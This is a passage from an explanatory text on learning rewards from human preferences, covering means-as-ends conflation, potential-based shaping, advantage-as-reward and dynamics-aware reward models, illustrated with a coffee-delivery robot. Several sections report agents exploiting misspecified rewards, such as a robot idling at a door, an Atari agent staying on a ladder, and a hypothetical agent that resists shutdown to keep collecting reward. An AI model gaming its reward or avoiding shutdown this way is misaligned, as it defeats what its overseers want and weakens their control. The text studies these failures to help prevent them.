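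Rewarding a means as though it were an end can help, but the amount of reward matters. In a version of the experiment where agents lived longer and food was available only in the second half of their lives, some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time than the best one did, and those agents didn't take the time to eat. Singh and colleagues could find the right amount because they could count meals. Whoever trains Ana's robot has only her answers to go by. If some of those answers are meant to steer the robot and the algorithm treats them all as statements of what she wants, it will reward some means by an amount nobody has checked.

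### How little it takes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy work out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how much steering is enough to ruin a goal. Write r for the reward that expresses what the person wants, and V\* for the value of each state under optimal behaviour. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling it and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At a degree of 0.1, the forecast of future reward has a weight of one tenth. Rescaling and adding a constant make no difference here, because the three researchers judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, and neither operation changes which policy has the highest average.

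Their example has three states and two actions, move and stay. The following is a simplified version, with numbers in place of their symbols and the coffee robot in place of an abstract agent:

- In the kitchen, the reward is 0. If the robot tries to move on, it has a 1 per cent chance per step of getting a fresh cup and reaching Ana's door.
- At the door, the reward is −1, because the robot is in people's way. It can go in and hand over the coffee, or stay where it is.
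- At Ana's desk, the reward is 20, and the robot then returns to the kitchen.

A robot that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the kitchen, one at the door and one at the desk. It earns 19 in those 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do. The worst it can do is stay at the door, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the learned reward gives the door +1 instead of −1, because Ana kept preferring clips in which the robot had reached it. Moving on then averages 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the door averages 1. The robot therefore stands at her door with the coffee and never brings it in. Any score above about 0.2 for the door has this effect, even though the desk still scores 20. The robot can be at the door in every step but at the desk in only one step out of 102, so a point at the door counts about a hundred times as much as a point at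 the desk.

The door is almost as valuable as the desk, because delivery is only one step away. If we set the kitchen's value to 0, the door's is about 18.6 and the desk's about 19.8. When we mix these values into the true reward, the robot starts to prefer staying at the door once the degree of conflation reaches about 0.06. Scoring the door +1 amounts to a degree of about 0.10. At 0.05 the robot still delivers coffee as well as ever, so a small increase takes it from the best possible behaviour to the worst. Making delivery more rewarding doesn't help, because the door's value rises too. If the reward at the desk were 2,000 instead of 20, a degree of about 0.01 would be enough to make the robot prefer the door.

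Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this result to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If the reward at the goal is large enough and the chance of leaving the first state is small enough, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1 per step. For a degree of 0.1, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's proof requires a chance below about 0.03 and a reward above 900, but the coffee robot example shows that the failure can begin at much less extreme values.

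Theorem 2 shows how a reward model could come to conflate reward and value. It assumes that people compare clips by bootstrapped return, which includes their forecast of what comes next, while the algorithm models them as adding up only the rewards inside each clip. Each query shows two single steps from the same state, so the person chooses by the value of the states where the steps end. The algorithm can explain that choice only through reward, so it gives each of those states a reward that matches its value. With unlimited answers, and queries that link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, and the degree of conflation is 1.

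Theorem 3 puts such a reward model into the three-state task. If ε is the chance of leaving the first state and M the reward at the goal, the trained agent earns −1 per step whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

For the coffee robot, with ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.01. Delivery is worthwhile only if M is above 1, because the robot receives a penalty of 1 for standing at the door on the way. The failure therefore covers almost every case in which there is a reason to deliver coffee.

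Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect severe failures in that case too. Theorem 2 holds for any task of this kind, but their proofs of bad behavior cover only the three-state task. They also doubt that a real reward model would be an exact mixture of the two functions. For other tasks, they give two warning signs. One is a highly rewarding state that the agent can't visit often. The other is a valuable state that the agent can occupy as often as it chooses, although the true reward there is well below average.

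They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on comparisons between transcripts of professional sessions. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. If the reward model rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. They also consider a person who wants an agent to shut down. An agent rewarded for each step towards shutting down has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

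### The agent on the ladder

The nearest thing to a real case comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without access to the score. The agents began by imitating expert play. A teacher then compared clips of about 1.7 seconds, and the agents maximised a reward model fitted to those comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key, one agent climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there.

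Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy interpret this as conflating a means with a goal. Being on the top rung is a means of getting the key, and in a video of the run, the learned reward is high when the agent moves up the ladder. The agent can collect the reward for completing the level only once, but it can stay on the top rung indefinitely.

This fits what the agent did, but it probably doesn't fit the account of human choice in Theorem 2. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) attribute the ladder case to human choices. But Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model here from the best of several runs, and they did several runs only with a simulated teacher, so the teacher was probably simulated. The simulated teacher compared clips by the game's own reward, so it had no forecasts to express. Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the behavior to imprecise timing in the learned reward.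 Their reward models matched the true reward well over long stretches of play but less well over short ones, and an agent can exploit a model that gives reward a little too early. If they are right, a reward model can learn to reward a means even when the teacher judges only ends.

The failure also depended on how they trained the agent. They froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. When the teacher kept answering queries during training, they found no lasting failures of this kind, because clips of the agent exploiting the reward model soon came up for comparison and the teacher could mark them down. This protection requires more answers from the teacher. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at their assumed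 rate of 750 an hour.

The runs with human teachers are better evidence that people mix advice into their answers. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors still prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so an agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. "Hit the ball" is guidance by the working test, since anyone who knows the game would say it. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in certain directions, which produced "reward pits" in which the agent repeated the same fruitless moves.

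In Beamrider, human answers led to higher scores than simulated ones, probably because the advice in them happened to help. Some of the trouble in Montezuma's Revenge came from labelling mistakes rather than advice. The contractors mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of clips, and that game is very sensitive to errors.

### Giving credit and taking it back

People who wrote reward functions by hand met this problem long before anyone fitted reward functions to comparisons. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a 1998 example in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal and collect reward indefinitely. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to the form of the extra reward, and found a form that avoids them.

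The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state looks. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. If the potential rises as the bicycle nears the goal, riding towards the goal earns extra reward and riding away loses it again.

To see why this leaves the goal alone, add up the extra rewards over T steps, discounting each one as the agent does:

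[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so these terms cancel (a telescoping sum). If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. Similarly, the optimal Q-value of every action in a state s falls by Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays the same.

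Encouragement for the coffee robot can take this form, with a potential of 0 in the kitchen, 10 at the door and 15 at the desk, and no discounting. The robot earns an extra 10 on reaching the door and 5 on reaching the desk, then loses 15 on going back to the kitchen. These add up to zero, so a round of delivery still averages 19/102. If the robot stays at the door, it earns an extra 10 − 10 = 0 per step and still averages −1. The encouragement for reaching the door is much larger than in the version that scored the door +1, but it does no harm because the robot gets it for arriving, not for staying. No potential could reproduce the harmful version, since without discounting a robot that stays put always earns an extra Φ − Φ = 0. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) contains a general proof for average reward, and uses it to let an agent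 learn the best policy even where that policy violates the advice.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by showing that, with discounting, a robot can earn some extra reward by going round in circles. Suppose the door has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.99. Staying there earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 10. Any other policy that starts at the door earns the same total in extra reward, so the robot still has no reason to stay.

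### What the guarantee requires

When a task has an end, the last term in the sum doesn't shrink to zero, so the designer has to set the potential of every end state to zero. Suppose the robot's task ends either when it hands over the coffee, for a reward of 20, or when it puts the cup down on a table in the hall, for a reward of 0. If the table has a potential of 25 because it is close to Ana, and her desk has a potential of 0, the robot gets more total reward by leaving her coffee in the hall. With both potentials at zero, it brings the coffee to her.

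The basic theorem also requires the potential to depend only on the state, but much advice is about actions, such as "turn left here". A potential Φ(s, a) can depend on the action, but the shaped Q-values are then too low by a different amount for each action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) corrects this by adding Φ(s, a) back to each Q-value before choosing the action with the highest result. Other researchers had proposed a way to turn any advice, expressed as a reward function, into a potential that changes over time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can alter the best policy. Their own method gradually reduces the influence of the advice to zero by the end of training.

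*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng and colleagues, proves that no broader rule is safe for a designer who knows nothing about the dynamics or the true reward. Apart from bonuses that follow this rule and positive linear transformations, its abstract says, any change to the reward "may yield suboptimal policies". A particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know the task to be sure.

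The potential itself can be wrong without affecting the guarantee. Eric Wiewiora's proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* makes it easier to see why. Take one Q-learning agent that receives the shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero. Take another that receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s). If both go through the same experience, the correction that the first agent makes at each step is proportional to

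r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

where Q′ are its own estimates. Since the second agent's estimates are Q = Q′ + Φ, this is the same as r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the ordinary Q-learning correction. The two agents therefore learn the same things at the same moments. Advice in the form of a potential works as a first guess, which experience goes on to correct.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns, even though it does not change the best policy, so a poor choice still wastes time. The theorem describes what the agent would do after enough experience, and an agent that stops training early may still be influenced by the advice. Still, the guarantee makes it less risky to get advice from fallible sources, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping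 with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets the potentials from a model that interprets images.

Ana mistakenly believes the hall is wet and warns the robot about it. If the algorithm turns her warning into a penalty for entering the hall, the robot will avoid the hall even after it has found the floor dry. Giving the hall a low potential instead may make the robot avoid it at first, but with enough experience the robot will use the hall whenever that is the better route.

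For the same reason, a preference should not be encoded as a potential. On a dry floor, the short way through the study was worth 9.4 and the detour 8, and Ana's penalty of 5 for interrupting a call made the detour better. Suppose someone enters her rule as a potential of −5 for the study. The robot loses 5 on entering and gets 5 back on leaving, so the short way is still worth 9.4 and the robot interrupts her call. Potential-based shaping can keep guidance from changing the goal, but someone must first decide which of Ana's statements are guidance. If they mistake a preference for guidance, the robot will learn to ignore something she wants.

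### Why advantage can serve as reward when value cannot

All this might suggest that a reward model fitted to forward-looking answers is bound to fail. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, come to a milder conclusion. They suppose that people compare clips by regret, while the algorithm assumes that they add up the rewards inside each clip. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage,

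A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

and trains the agent on it as though it were reward. If the algorithm learns A\* exactly, this mistake does not change the best policy. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all the others are below 0. An agent that always picks the best action earns 0 in total, no behaviour can earn more, and anything else earns less.

Advantage is a shaped reward. If V\* is the potential, a step earns r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). The expected value of the first two terms is Q\*(s, a), so on average the step earns A\*(s, a). Ng and colleagues had already identified V\* as an especially good potential, because an agent with this reward can identify the best action by looking only one step ahead. Using value as reward omits the subtraction, so the robot gets credit for reaching a promising state, and the next step doesn't subtract that credit.

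The coffee robot's task is endless and undiscounted, so its advantages also subtract the best average reward, 0.19 per step. This doesn't change how the actions rank. Moving on has an advantage of 0 in every state. Staying at the door has an advantage of about −1.19, because the robot gets −1 for being in the way and gives up 0.19 by not delivering.

| What the robot maximises | Average when it keeps delivering | Average when it stays at the door |
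|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |
| True reward, but with the door scored +1 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Value | 0.38 | 18.6 |
| True reward plus potential-based shaping | 0.19 | −1 |
| Advantage | 0 | −1.19 |

Whether an algorithm learns value or advantage depends on how people answer and on what the reward model can represent. Suppose a person with correct beliefs compares two single-step clips that start in the same state and have deterministic outcomes. Regret and bootstrapped return then predict the same answers, because the value of the starting state is the same for both clips and cancels. In Theorem 2, however, the learned reward depends only on the state, so Ana's approval of going to the door can only become a reward for being at the door. Knox and colleagues let the learned function depend on the action as well, so her approval can raise the score for setting off, while standing around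 at the door can still score low. When clips start in different states, regret and bootstrapped return can predict different answers, because someone who goes by her forecast may favour a clip simply for starting closer to her desk.

This suggests that a reward model should take the action as input if people judge decisions, but there is little evidence for that. Ibarz and colleagues gave their reward model four successive frames of the game without the action, and adding the action did not improve performance.

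### When errors add up around a loop

A reward model never learns the advantage exactly, and small errors can add up if the agent can repeat them. In the grid where each step costs 1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, so a step forward and a step back total −2. Suppose the learned scores are all too high by 1.5, so that a step forward scores 1.5 and a step back scores −0.5. The round trip now earns 1, and a robot that maximises the total will go back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal. Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal this error, just as it cannot reveal a constant added to every reward.

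Errors in the advice can also make every loop lose reward, and the agent then hurries to end the task. That does no harm if the task is to deliver coffee, but a robot meant to keep the house tidy for as long as possible might drive down the stairs to end the task early.

Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grids, with simulated answers based on regret. They used each learned advantage function in two ways. One agent treated it as reward and maximised the total, and the other picked the action with the highest learned score in each state. A shift that affects every action in a state equally does not change the second agent's choice. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the most rewarding loop's total predicted the result. When the total was positive, the reward-maximising agent did worse in tasks it should have finished, and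 when it was negative, that agent did worse in tasks where it should have kept going. In the remaining two runs, both agents were nearly optimal.

So the mistake is often harmless and can even be useful. On another set of 100 grids, Q-learning improved faster with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward, as one would expect from a shaped reward. But the algorithm had fitted that advantage function to 100,000 error-free comparisons, far more than Ana will ever answer.

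Knox and colleagues suggest continuing some clips past the end of the task, with the agent staying in the end state and receiving no reward. This gives the algorithm a fixed zero to compare everything else against. It moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Subtracting each state's best score from every score in that state would make the best score exactly 0, and on the 90 grids this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because if people had actually been comparing clips by the rewards inside them, the subtraction could change the best policy.

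People who rate single actions may cause the same problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a 2015 study in which Ho and colleagues found that people often reward an action for how good it is compared with the best one available. An agent that treated these ratings as reward could learn to stay in states that were not rewarding at all. Most of the rewards that people gave Sophie, the simulated baker, were positive, so it would not be surprising if the rewards around some loops also added up to a positive total.

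Chatbots largely avoid the problem because of how developers train them. In the systems that Knox and colleagues discuss, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, the algorithm treats each reply as a separate task and maximizes its score without counting rewards from later turns, so it has no loop to exploit. Knox and colleagues argue that ignoring later rewards makes more sense if the learned score is an advantage than if it is a reward, since an agent with exact advantages can safely do so.

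Picking the action with the highest advantage is a problem for anyone who wants to keep preferences separate from guidance, because an advantage depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. While the floor was wet, and before Ana took her call, the short way was worth 7 and the detour 8, so choosing the short way had an advantage of −1. When the floor dries, the short way is worth 9.4 and its advantage should be 0. A robot that has stored only the old advantages will keep taking the detour, but one that has stored Ana's reward separately can work out the new route without asking her, provided it can learn on its own how often it now spills the coffee.

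## Learning dynamics and task structure from the agent's own experience

Ana's robot can learn how often it spills coffee from its own attempts to carry it. At each step, it records the state, its action and the next state, and nobody has to label the record. After an afternoon, the robot has thousands of these records, while Ana may have answered twenty questions.

A recorded step also carries far more information about the dynamics than a person's answer, because it shows the whole next state, while a comparison only picks one of two clips. In experiments on small puzzle games in *RENEW*, a model that learned only from answers about which of two imagined clips is more realistic needed about a million error-free comparisons of randomly chosen clips to match one trained on 1,000 observed steps. At ten seconds per answer, that would take a person about 2,800 hours. Asking makes more sense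 when further experience would be dangerous or impossible to collect. The RENEW method reduces the number of comparisons needed by asking mainly about situations where an existing model is least certain. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 simulated comparisons chosen this way raised the model's prediction accuracy from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent.

### The experience that PEBBLE leaves unused

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published the PEBBLE algorithm in 2021, and researchers have compared many later methods with it. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) describes how the agent first explores without any reward, trying to reach as many different states as it can so that the teacher will have varied clips to compare. The agent then asks for comparisons at intervals, fits a reward model to the answers and trains on the rewards that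 model predicts. It stores its past steps in a replay buffer and rescores them all whenever the reward model changes.

PEBBLE learns how to act from all of its experience, but its reward model learns only from the clips that somebody compared. Fifty comparisons of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 of the perhaps 500,000 steps the agent takes. The reward model has to learn from these both what the person wants and which situations are alike. Suppose Ana rejects a clip in which the robot turns the handle of the study door during a call. If no compared clip shows the robot nudging the door open with its tray, nothing in the comparisons teaches the reward model to score that lower, even though both actions open the door in the robot's own records.

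### Predicting what follows an action

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, use these records to train part of the reward model itself. Their method, REED, works as follows:

1. Neural networks turn the state and the action into lists of numbers, and combine these into a single code for the step.
2. A very simple function, such as one linear layer, uses this code to predict the code of the next state.
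3. Training adjusts the networks until the prediction matches the code of the state that actually followed. Every step in the replay buffer takes part, whether or not anyone has compared it.
4. Another linear layer turns the code of the step into a reward, which the algorithm fits to the teacher's comparisons in the usual way.

Because the predicting function is so simple, the code has to contain most of the information about dynamics. Actions with the same outcome then tend to get similar codes, so Ana's answer about the door handle also applies to the tray.

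REED adds nothing to the reward. The environment's dynamics influence which steps the reward model treats as similar, and the person's comparisons determine which steps it scores highly. This avoids the most direct way for advice to become a goal, though REED has no guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

Metcalf and colleagues tried two ways of matching the prediction to the next state. The "distillation" version only requires the codes for the predicted and actual next states to point in the same direction. The networks can satisfy this by giving every state the same code, and they often did so on robot-arm tasks, where the observations differ little from one moment to the next. In the "contrastive" version, the networks have to pick out the true next state from a batch of candidates, which is impossible if all the codes are equal.

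The table shows results on three simulated walking and running tasks. A score of 1 means the agent earned as much during training as one trained on the true reward.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 comparisons | REED (distillation), 50 | REED (contrastive), 50 | PEBBLE, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Running cheetah | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

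According to the abstract, REED achieves with 50 comparisons what existing methods achieve with 500. The main results table supports this for the four-legged walker. On the other two tasks, REED closes most but not all of the gap. The abstract also reports a score of 83 per cent for REED on the four-legged walker, but the table lists that score for a competing method, MRN, which adjusts the reward model using the agent's own value estimates.

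The gains were smaller on the robot-arm tasks. With 2,500 comparisons, contrastive REED raised the score for pressing a button from 0.37 to 0.49, but with 10,000 it made no difference. There is good evidence that the gains come from learning the dynamics. When Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with one based on altered images, the two-legged walker's score with 50 comparisons rose only from 5.5 to 5.6 per cent.

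### Counting the steps between states

Two spots on either side of the study wall may be 20 centimetres apart, yet the robot needs thirty steps to drive from one to the other. A reward model that takes coordinates as input receives nearly identical values for both spots. It could then extend Ana's objection from the study to the hall, or her approval from the hall to the study.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, correct this with action distance, the number of steps the agent can expect to need to get from one state to another. To estimate it, the algorithm picks two states from the same run and counts the steps between them. If e(s) is the reward model's internal code for a state and d is the count, the loss for the pair is

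(‖e(s₁) − e(s₂)‖² − d)²

This loss is smallest when the squared distance between the codes equals the number of steps, so the codes for the two sides of the wall move far apart. The number of steps depends on the agent's behavior as well as the house, since a robot that wanders takes more steps than one that drives straight. The algorithm therefore uses only recent runs.

The full loss has three parts:

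L = L(comparisons) + 0.5 L(triplet) + 3 L(distance)

The comparison loss is the standard one, which measures how poorly the predicted rewards fit the teacher's answers. The triplet loss moves the predicted rewards of an unjudged clip towards those of clips the teacher preferred and away from those of clips she rejected. Verma and colleagues justify this by assuming that the teacher would prefer any clip the agent has not asked about, which they call a "paternalistic choice".

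Ana and Tomas would count the same number of steps between two rooms, so the distance loss contains only guidance. The triplet loss, however, depends on an assumption about what Ana likes. Suppose the robot has cut through the study in a hundred clips and shown her one, which she rejected. The triplet loss treats the other ninety-nine as clips she would prefer, and only her one answer counters this.

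Verma and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with a simulated teacher. With 1,000 comparisons on the four-legged walker, PEBBLE reached a return of about 400, while the combined loss came close to the return of an agent trained on the true reward, about 980. In the other task, a robot arm swept an object into a target area. With 10,000 comparisons, the combined loss succeeded almost every time, against about 75 per cent for SURF, a method that adds the reward model's confident guesses to the teacher's answers. Each of the two new losses also beat PEBBLE when used alone. Someone building Ana's robot could therefore use the distance loss and leave out the assumption about her wishes, though the robot would perform somewhat worse.

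### Deciding which moments deserve credit

When Ana picks one fifty-step clip over another, her answer doesn't show which steps made her choose it. Many reward functions give the clip she chose a higher total, and with few answers the choice among them is close to arbitrary. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, narrow the choice with a world model, which learns from the agent's experience to predict the next state from the steps before it. Their world model is a transformer, a neural network that gives each earlier step an attention weight when predicting. They assume that the steps with the most weight, those that best summarise the clip in hindsight, are the ones a person would have noticed.

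The method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds up the predicted rewards in a clip and shares out the total in proportion to the attention weights:

target for step t = (attention weight of step t) × (predicted return of the clip)

Suppose a clip has five steps and a predicted return of 10, and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The targets are then 1, 1, 5, 2 and 1. If the robot opens a door in the third step, that action gets half the credit. An extra loss pulls the predicted rewards towards these targets, while the ordinary loss keeps fitting them to the comparisons.

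Verma and Metcalf tested this on six robot-arm tasks and three locomotion tasks, with budgets of 100 to 10,000 simulated comparisons. Measured relative to an agent trained on the true reward, their method's average score was 0.66 on the arm tasks and 0.59 on locomotion, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE. SURF scored higher on the two-legged walker. Giving every step equal credit did about as well as PEBBLE, so choosing which steps get credit accounts for much of the gain. When they weighted the extra loss so heavily that the comparisons no longer mattered, the agent learned nothing useful, since the world model can indicate which steps might deserve credit but not whether the person liked what happened in them.

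Verma and Metcalf (2022) first tried the idea on an 8 × 8 grid in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, calculating the weights from eight yes-or-no symbols, such as "at the top edge". The agent had to reach the opposite corner, and a perfect simulated teacher preferred clips closer to it. Their method needed 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96. PEBBLE struggled largely because it gave every square a positive reward, the error that comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal. When Verma and Metcalf forced all the rewards to be negative, both methods found the best route, but theirs still recovered the teacher's reward more accurately.

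The formula in Hindsight PRIOR causes a problem for someone like Ana. Attention weights are never negative, so all the targets in a clip have the same sign. If a clip contains a delivery worth 5 and an interruption worth −5, its return is 0 and so is every target. The extra loss then pulls both rewards towards zero, and only her comparisons keep them apart. The method can also pick the wrong moments for her. A beep during a call hardly changes where the robot goes next, so a world model will probably give it little weight, though it may be the only thing in the clip that she minded. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important. A robot that gets credit for opening doors, which is usually just a means to an end, might also open them more often than anybody wants, though they report no such failure.

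### Labelling poor behaviour before the first question

Muslimani and Taylor's Sub-optimal Data Pre-training makes use of bad behaviour, which is easy to collect. An agent takes 50,000 random steps, and the algorithm labels each one with the lowest possible reward. The reward model trains on these labels before the teacher answers any questions. The agent then trains briefly on the same data, which changes its behaviour so that the teacher's first questions aren't about random actions.

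Muslimani and Taylor added this to PEBBLE, SURF, MRN and RUNE, which encourages the agent to explore where the reward model is uncertain. They tested it on four locomotion and balancing tasks and five robot-arm tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and did no significant harm in the rest. The original algorithms had access to the same random data, so extra data alone does not explain the gains. In a version where a simulated teacher rated single clips, as few as 60 ratings matched the final performance of an agent trained on the true reward.

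The method assumes that everyone agrees on which behaviour is poor. They probably would agree about a robot arm waving at random, and the label would then count as guidance under the working test. But Muslimani and Taylor also used data from related tasks. To train a figure to walk, they took clips from an agent that had partly learned to stand and gave those the lowest reward too. A person who wanted the figure to stand upright, like the adviser in the humanoid study, would start with a reward model that had already learned to give attempts at standing the lowest reward. Similarly, clips of a robot moving around the kitchen without delivering coffee might be labelled poor, but Ana may want the robot to stay there while she is on a call.

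*Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) makes a third assumption about unjudged behaviour. Before the teacher is asked anything, the method trains the reward model to give the same reward to every state the agent has visited. On two small grids with a simulated teacher, this improved results and made them less dependent on the network's random starting values.

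One method assumes that unjudged behaviour is good, another that it is as bad as possible, and a third that it is all equally good, and each did better than the PEBBLE versions it was compared with. The data differ somewhat, since Muslimani and Taylor's come from an agent acting at random, while the triplet loss also uses clips from later in training, when the agent has improved. Even so, each assumption may help partly by giving the reward model a steadier start. Equal rewards would be the safest choice for a person with unusual wishes, because what counts as good then depends on her answers.

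### Learning the dynamics before asking anything

These methods all teach the reward model something about dynamics. A newer approach learns the dynamics first and uses the comparisons only to choose a goal. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, build on the fact that the value of an action is a sum over future states:

value = sum of (expected discounted visits to a state) × (reward in that state)

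On the wet floor, the expected visits were 0.9 deliveries and 0.1 spills per trip. These numbers depend on the floor, while Ana chose the rewards of 10 for a delivery and −20 for a spill. If she changes her mind about spills, the robot can recalculate the route's value without driving it again.

A table of visits for every pair of states would be far too large, so the algorithm approximates each entry by multiplying two lists of numbers, F and B. F describes the current state and action, and B describes the state that the agent may reach. A third list, z, usually a few hundred numbers long, describes the goal. F also depends on z, because where the agent goes depends on its goal. The algorithm learns F and B from recorded experience without any rewards, so the comparisons are needed only to determine z. The Bradley-Terry formula scores each clip by how well z matches the average of B over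 the clip, and the algorithm looks for the z that best explains the answers. With B fixed, this is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 comparisons each. With F and B fixed, the average return was 533 on four tasks with a two-legged walker, against 254 for the best competing method. On four tasks in which a point had to move to a corner, it was only 69, against 338 for the best competitor. When the comparisons could adjust F and B as well as z, the averages rose to 763 on the walker tasks and 571 on the corner tasks. But the separation is then no longer strict, because one person's answers have changed F and B, which describe the world. To serve Tomas too, the robot would need a copy of F and B from before Ana's answers changed them.

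The adjusted version needs few comparisons. On the four-legged walker, cutting them from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10 per cent, which makes the savings reported in 2023 and 2024 look less exceptional. However, the method's performance still depends on where the agent has been. It scored about 6 in one of the four corners, which hardly appeared in the recorded experience, compared with over 900 in the best corner. A robot that has never entered the study would probably have similar trouble with a rule about that room.

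*UBP2* (2026) also learns separate dynamics and reward models and uses both to plan which behaviour to try next. On most of the robot-arm tasks tested, its agent succeeded earlier than agents that learned without a dynamics model.

### What a simulated teacher wants

Most of these results come from simulated teachers. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain that studies with people are costly and complex, so researchers often generate the feedback from a known reward. This approach can test only some aspects of a method. Zhang, Lan and Zhao observe that most work assumes a "scripted teacher" with privileged access to the predefined reward.

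*B-Pref* (2021), a widely used benchmark, offers several simulated teachers. One always picks the clip with the higher return. Others skip a tenth of the questions, give more weight to the end of a clip, call near-ties equal, answer a tenth of the questions wrongly, or choose with some randomness. They all judge by the environment's reward, so they differ in how carefully they answer, but none represents a person with different preferences.

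The experiments therefore show that experience helps an agent recover a common task objective from fewer comparisons. This could benefit Ana, because a robot that needs 50 answers instead of 500 to learn to deliver coffee leaves her more time to teach it her own rules. The robot would not necessarily learn those rules ten times as fast. In the locomotion tasks, the reward depends largely on speed and posture, which a model has to represent anyway to predict the next state. Whether Ana is on a call has almost no effect on how the robot moves. A network trained to predict the next state can reduce its error by dropping whatever it cannot predict, such as when her phone will ring, and it would then have to relearn that information from her comparisons.

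Treating disagreement as error can also hide real differences in preference. *B-Pref* found that existing methods often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, and later work has tried to make them more robust. On one robot-arm task, Hindsight PRIOR did better with a fifth of the answers wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports stable results with up to 20 per cent of answers wrong, and puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25 per cent. Some of that disagreement is carelessness, but some may come from different preferences, like those of Ana and Tomas. An algorithm that pools their answers and treats the conflicts as errors can lose the preferences of whichever of them answers less often.

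### Trials with real people

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, leaving out work on language models. Fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the researchers. Only 41 per cent of the studies with human participants included non-experts.

They then ran their own trial with 16 people aged 18 to 70. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, using 40 comparisons, and twelve taught a cart to balance a pole, using 48 comparisons; three people did both. Each person taught one agent that used PEBBLE alone and another that also used Sub-optimal Data Pre-training. On both tasks, the pre-trained agents did significantly better in learning speed or final performance.

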